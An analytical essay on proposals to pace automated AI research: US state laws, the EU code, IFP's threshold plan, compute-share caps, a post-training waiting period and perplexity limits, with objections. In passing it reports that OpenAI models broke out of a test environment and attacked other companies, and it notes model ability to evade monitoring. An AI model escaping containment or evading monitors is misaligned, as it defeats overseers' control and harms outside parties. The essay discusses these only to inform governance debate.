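| RAISE Act (New York) | Covered | Not named | Yes | Much as in California |
| Code of Practice (EU) | Covered for models meant for the EU market | Named as a capability to consider | Yes, if it has signed | It must send the AI Office the new version and its reasons |

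IFP points out that neither state law requires disclosure specific to automated research. Neither would have made OpenAI report that its models had broken out of a test environment in July and attacked other companies. California does protect employees who report work they reasonably believe creates a catastrophic danger. That protection may be more useful than the frameworks, since staff will probably notice a takeoff before regulators do.

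Under the EU code, companies should also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their current ones. This is close to an early warning, but each company defines its own tiers. Because the code concerns models for the European market, a company that used its best research model only internally could argue that the code did not apply.

Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks makes firm promises riskier for them than vague ones. A company that promises to halt and then carries on has broken its framework, but a regulator has almost nothing to enforce if the company promised only to "strongly consider" pausing, as Anthropic does for a close race. Companies can also keep their most demanding promises outside the framework they write to comply with the law. OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level is in its Preparedness Framework, while a separate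 framework covers the risks that Californian and European law define. Anthropic likewise has a compliance framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, but it is doubtful whether California could enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary document.

Congress is considering bills that deal with internal research more directly. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from internal use and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, comes closest to a legal research automation threshold. According to IFP, it would require companies to report on a model used only internally if the model had shown, "when unprompted", that it could substantially speed up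 or automate AI research. The word "unprompted" could exclude most real cases, because researchers normally tell their agents what to work on.

AI legislation has largely stalled in Washington. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, though the White House may resist. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei) describes political institutions as very slow. If the pace of AI research doubled every four months, it would rise eightfold in the time Congress took to spend a year on a bill.

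### From an open letter to a plan

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which had more than 1,300 signatures by early August. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes its request for Washington to back international work on technical and regulatory tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories wanted the ability to slow development rather than an immediate slowdown, so the letter has no trigger and doesn't require anyone to act.

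IFP says the letter rests on three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would be seriously risky, and building the option to pace it is a good response. IFP thinks there is empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but that the other two claims depend more on qualitative arguments. The letter doesn't justify any of the three claims in detail. It is useful as evidence mainly because so many people who see the research from inside were willing to sign it.

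In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for IFP, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) turn the request into an if-then plan. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would write guidelines that include thresholds for unacceptable risk from automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would consider offering it incentives to move chips and staff from the riskiest research to serving customers, building applications, making AI safer, or making society better able to withstand AI.

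CAISI would be the main body responsible for checking. IFP wants it to have at least $84 million a year, place its own staff inside AI companies and organise outside evaluators. To support an international agreement, IFP also wants the government and industry to develop technology that lets countries check one another's chip use.

IFP's plan could appeal to people who disagree about takeoff. Someone who expects research automation to stall can accept a high threshold because they don't expect any company to cross it. But IFP leaves CAISI to set the thresholds and does not say how large the incentives would be. The guidelines would not be binding, and a company that thought it was months from a decisive lead would need a very large incentive to follow them. IFP also does not argue that today's automation justifies moving resources.

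Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a numerical cap on the share of computing power that companies use for research that makes AI more capable. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. In their example, a company cuts the share for capabilities research from 64% to 19%. The share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for safety and other non-capabilities research rises from 4% to 11%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

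This proposal's greatest advantage is that it doesn't depend on anyone deciding that a threshold has been crossed. An auditor can also measure computing power more easily than the pace of progress. Classifying the work is the hard part. Research on making models follow instructions more reliably could count as safety, but it would also make them better research assistants. Auditors would also need a legal right to the data. METR had planned a similar check of how Anthropic divides its computation, but Anthropic dropped it.

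### A wait before each new model joins the research

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies with access like an employee's, a speed limit on self-improvement, and broader measures to pace the frontier. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block risky training.

The speed limit is the part aimed most directly at a rapid takeoff. After training a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei's comparison of the wait to "a control rod", which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

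How much a 60-day wait delays the next model depends on how much each new model speeds up research. Suppose a company trains a new model every four months, and each model doubles the pace of research once staff start using it. If staff must wait 60 days to use a new model, they spend two months on work that would take one month at the new pace. The rest takes three months, so the next model arrives after five months instead of four. If each new model speeds up research by only 10%, the same wait delays the next model by about five days.

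| | Each model doubles the pace | Each model raises the pace by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Time between models, no wait | 4 months | 4 months |
| Time between models, 60-day wait | 5 months | 4 months and 5 days |
| Time between models, 90-day wait | 5.5 months | 4 months and 8 days |
| Rise in pace over a year, no wait | 8x | 1.33x |
| Rise in pace over a year, 60-day wait | 5.3x | 1.31x |
| Rise in pace over a year, 90-day wait | 4.5x | 1.31x |

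In either case, people get two or three months to examine each model before using it to help build its successor. The wait slows development only a little when the feedback loop is weak and more when it is strong, as it should. But it doesn't stop the acceleration. In the fast case, the pace doubles every five and a half months even with a 90-day wait.

Gould and Bostock tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's much more detailed model of a takeoff. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one. In his earlier essay, Amodei hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two, and this measure alone would provide far less.

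An evaluator inside the company could check the wait fairly easily, using computer logs of which model researchers were using. Deciding what counts as "much stronger" would be harder. A company could train ten models in a row, each of which speeds up research by 7%. Together they would roughly double the pace of research, but the company could argue that none of them was much stronger than the one before. A law would have to be based on the total gain since the last wait.

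The purpose of the work could also be disputed. Under Anthropic's 14-day version, the company will not use a new model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models, but may use it for safety research. That exception is sensible because safety researchers need strong models too, but a better monitoring tool built by one team might help another team train a more capable agent.

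### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

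*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports Altman and Brockman's proposal that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They do not say where the limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

The yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, a model reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N pieces that actually came next, then

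loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always assigns a one-in-ten chance to the correct next piece of text has a perplexity of 10. If that chance rises to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. Because perplexity falls as models improve, a cap on ability would set a minimum perplexity. Companies would agree not to train a model that scored below that minimum until they had met a safety milestone.

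OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed this in November and published the company's scores. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for limits than the amount of computing, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing more efficiently. A company that discovered a better training method could stay under a limit on computing while its models improved rapidly, but the models' perplexity would show the gain.

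Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the proposal but thinks basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks. The biggest is that loss measures only pretraining and misses what a model learns afterwards from reinforcement learning. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, a gap about as large as the gain Anthropic's own models used to make in a year. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

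Kaplan also argues that a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse without weakening the model. Limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

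*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how to cheat a perplexity limit. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, although it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch that trick, but they would find it harder to judge a company that had changed how it splits text into tokens, or had started training its models to predict several tokens at once, because it might have good technical reasons for doing so.

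They also worry about progress that companies discover but don't use. If researchers keep finding better methods while a limit holds back training, a company that breaks the limit, or a thief who steals the methods, could quickly catch up with the old trend. Most forms of pacing have this problem. Under a cap on computing for research, for example, a company could later move its chips back to research and make sudden progress.

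As a research automation threshold, the proposed limit on perplexity has one especially serious weakness, the most serious of all: it omits reinforcement learning, where models learn to write code and act as agents. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. If so, a takeoff could begin while companies were still complying with the limit. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because companies could add other limits after agreeing on one.

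Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These cover the main gaps, but Anthropic and METR have struggled all year to measure the last one. Perplexity is far easier to measure, so it could be one of several limits, and companies would have to stop at whichever they reached first.

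The exchange also weakens the case for secrecy. Pachocki acknowledged that the scores give competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands, but thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Anthropic then shared its own curve, a month after redacting much of METR's assessment. Having shared the curve, Anthropic will find it harder to defend withholding even a rounded figure for how fast its training methods are improving.

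### The case against pacing

The leading companies might write rules to suit themselves. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that a commercial race to the bottom makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should police itself, especially with Anthropic in the lead and preparing to sell shares. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) notes that people have accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

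Most of these rules would burden the leader more than its competitors. If the leading company is eight months ahead and has to stop at a shared limit, the others can use those months to catch up. Audits and resident evaluators cost small companies proportionally more, but a law can exempt them, as California's does. Karpf's objection is stronger where it concerns who decides. That part applies most to OpenAI's proposal, in which the companies would agree on the limits among themselves, and least to a statute that legislators can amend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mainly be a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and should not weaken companies' liability for harm. Both conditions would make regulatory capture harder.

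Others object that US rules would only give China the lead. This concern also shapes Anthropic's position. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the company would support a pause only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. Lifland and colleagues reply that pacing in the US would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American methods, and weaker US models would give them less to copy.

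This reply is convincing for a short delay but not for a long one. Chinese companies also do their own research, and a slowdown of several years would give them time to overtake whatever they had been copying. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. The wait of about four months is much easier, because any country with a longer lead than that would still be ahead afterward, and better security and chip export controls could protect some of its lead.

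A different argument is that governments should focus on resilience, so that society can withstand powerful AI whenever it arrives. This argument is strong in cybersecurity, where defenders who get early access to a new model can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. IFP recommends more spending on cybersecurity and biosecurity, which would be useful even if automated research never caused a takeoff.

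But human bodies can't be patched like software, and IFP warns that defences against some new biological threats may not be ready in time. Resilience also takes time to build, which gives its supporters a reason to want pacing. If new models arrive every five months instead of every four, hospitals and software companies have 25% more time to prepare for each one. IFP's plan would avoid a choice between pacing and resilience by directing some chips and staff to resilience after a company crossed a threshold.

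The last objection is that the proposals are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that a takeoff would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The actual delay would be much shorter, because research would continue with the older model during each wait.

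Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Lifland would instead pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as the US could without losing its lead. The two disagree mainly about how close researchers are to making superintelligence safe. A mixture of waits and caps on computing might give researchers one more year if that is all they need, but none of the domestic proposals comes close to giving them ten.

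Someone who agrees with Lifland still has a reason to support the weaker measures. A law that put evaluators inside companies and required records of computing and model use would create much of what a longer slowdown needs, so the government could later lengthen the wait without starting again. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks Anthropic's own 14-day wait could grow over time. Politicians might treat a 60-day wait as having solved the problem. Legislators could reduce that risk by specifying in the law what evidence would make the wait longer, such as a decline in the accuracy of a company's forecasts about its own models.
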